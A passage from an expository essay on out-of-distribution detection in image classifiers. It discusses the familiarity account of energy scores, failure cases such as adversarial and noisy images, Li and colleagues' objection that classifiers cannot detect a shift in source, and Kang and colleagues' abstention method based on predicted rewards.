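The familiarity account itself predicts another kind of failure. Li and colleagues note that a network trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the features it uses respond to the dog. In their tests on ImageNet networks, all the logit-based scores performed close to chance on striped textures. A photograph of a cat beside an unknown animal is difficult for the same reason, since the cat's features can give the picture a low energy.

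Kang and colleagues report two exceptions in which the mechanism runs in reverse. In the first, they altered images of digits with an adversarial method, which changes the pixels in a direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered images produced stronger activations than the originals at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In the second, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages after the researchers added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs weakened the activations, as the hypothesis predicts.

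These images come from outside the training distribution but contain the features, so a score that measures familiarity accepts them. This mistake differs from the one with blurred animal pictures, which come from a familiar source but have few clear features.

### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that such errors come from using a classifier for OOD detection, not from defects in particular scores. A classifier learns which trained class an input resembles, but OOD detection requires determining whether the input came from a different source. In their view, no formula applied to the classifier's logits can turn uncertainty about the label into uncertainty about the source.

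They also examine several proposed remedies. One is to add an extra class trained on OOD examples. They tested this with a network trained on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another remedy is to measure how uncertain the network's weights are, given limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Larger networks help, but slowly. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet images, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and OOD examples fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest test.

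A defender of the energy score can reply that a useful ranking needs no density, since AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the inputs. If a veterinary clinic uses the three-animal network and X-rays are the only foreign images it receives, the score has to rank photographs of animals above X-rays but does not have to rank common photographs above rare ones. Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks, so they do not dispute that the rankings can be useful.

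The reply is right, but it makes the score's usefulness depend on which foreign inputs arrive. The clinic can collect X-rays and test the detector on them, but the developer of a self-driving car, an example Li and colleagues use, cannot collect every object that might appear on a road. Their objection is strongest there, because good results on one set of OOD images are weak evidence of good results on the next. Proving that the energy equals the log-density would not remove the difficulty, since the density of familiar inputs does not determine the ratio that a detector needs.

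Kang and colleagues show how to use familiarity without any claim about density. They trained a network to predict a reward for each action: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. For ten equally common classes, the best predictions without seeing the image are −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining. As they added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the predictions moved towards these values and the system declined more often. A standard classifier almost never declined. The method still depends on the features responding weakly to unfamiliar images, so an adversarial image or a foreign object with learned features could lead it to answer confidently.
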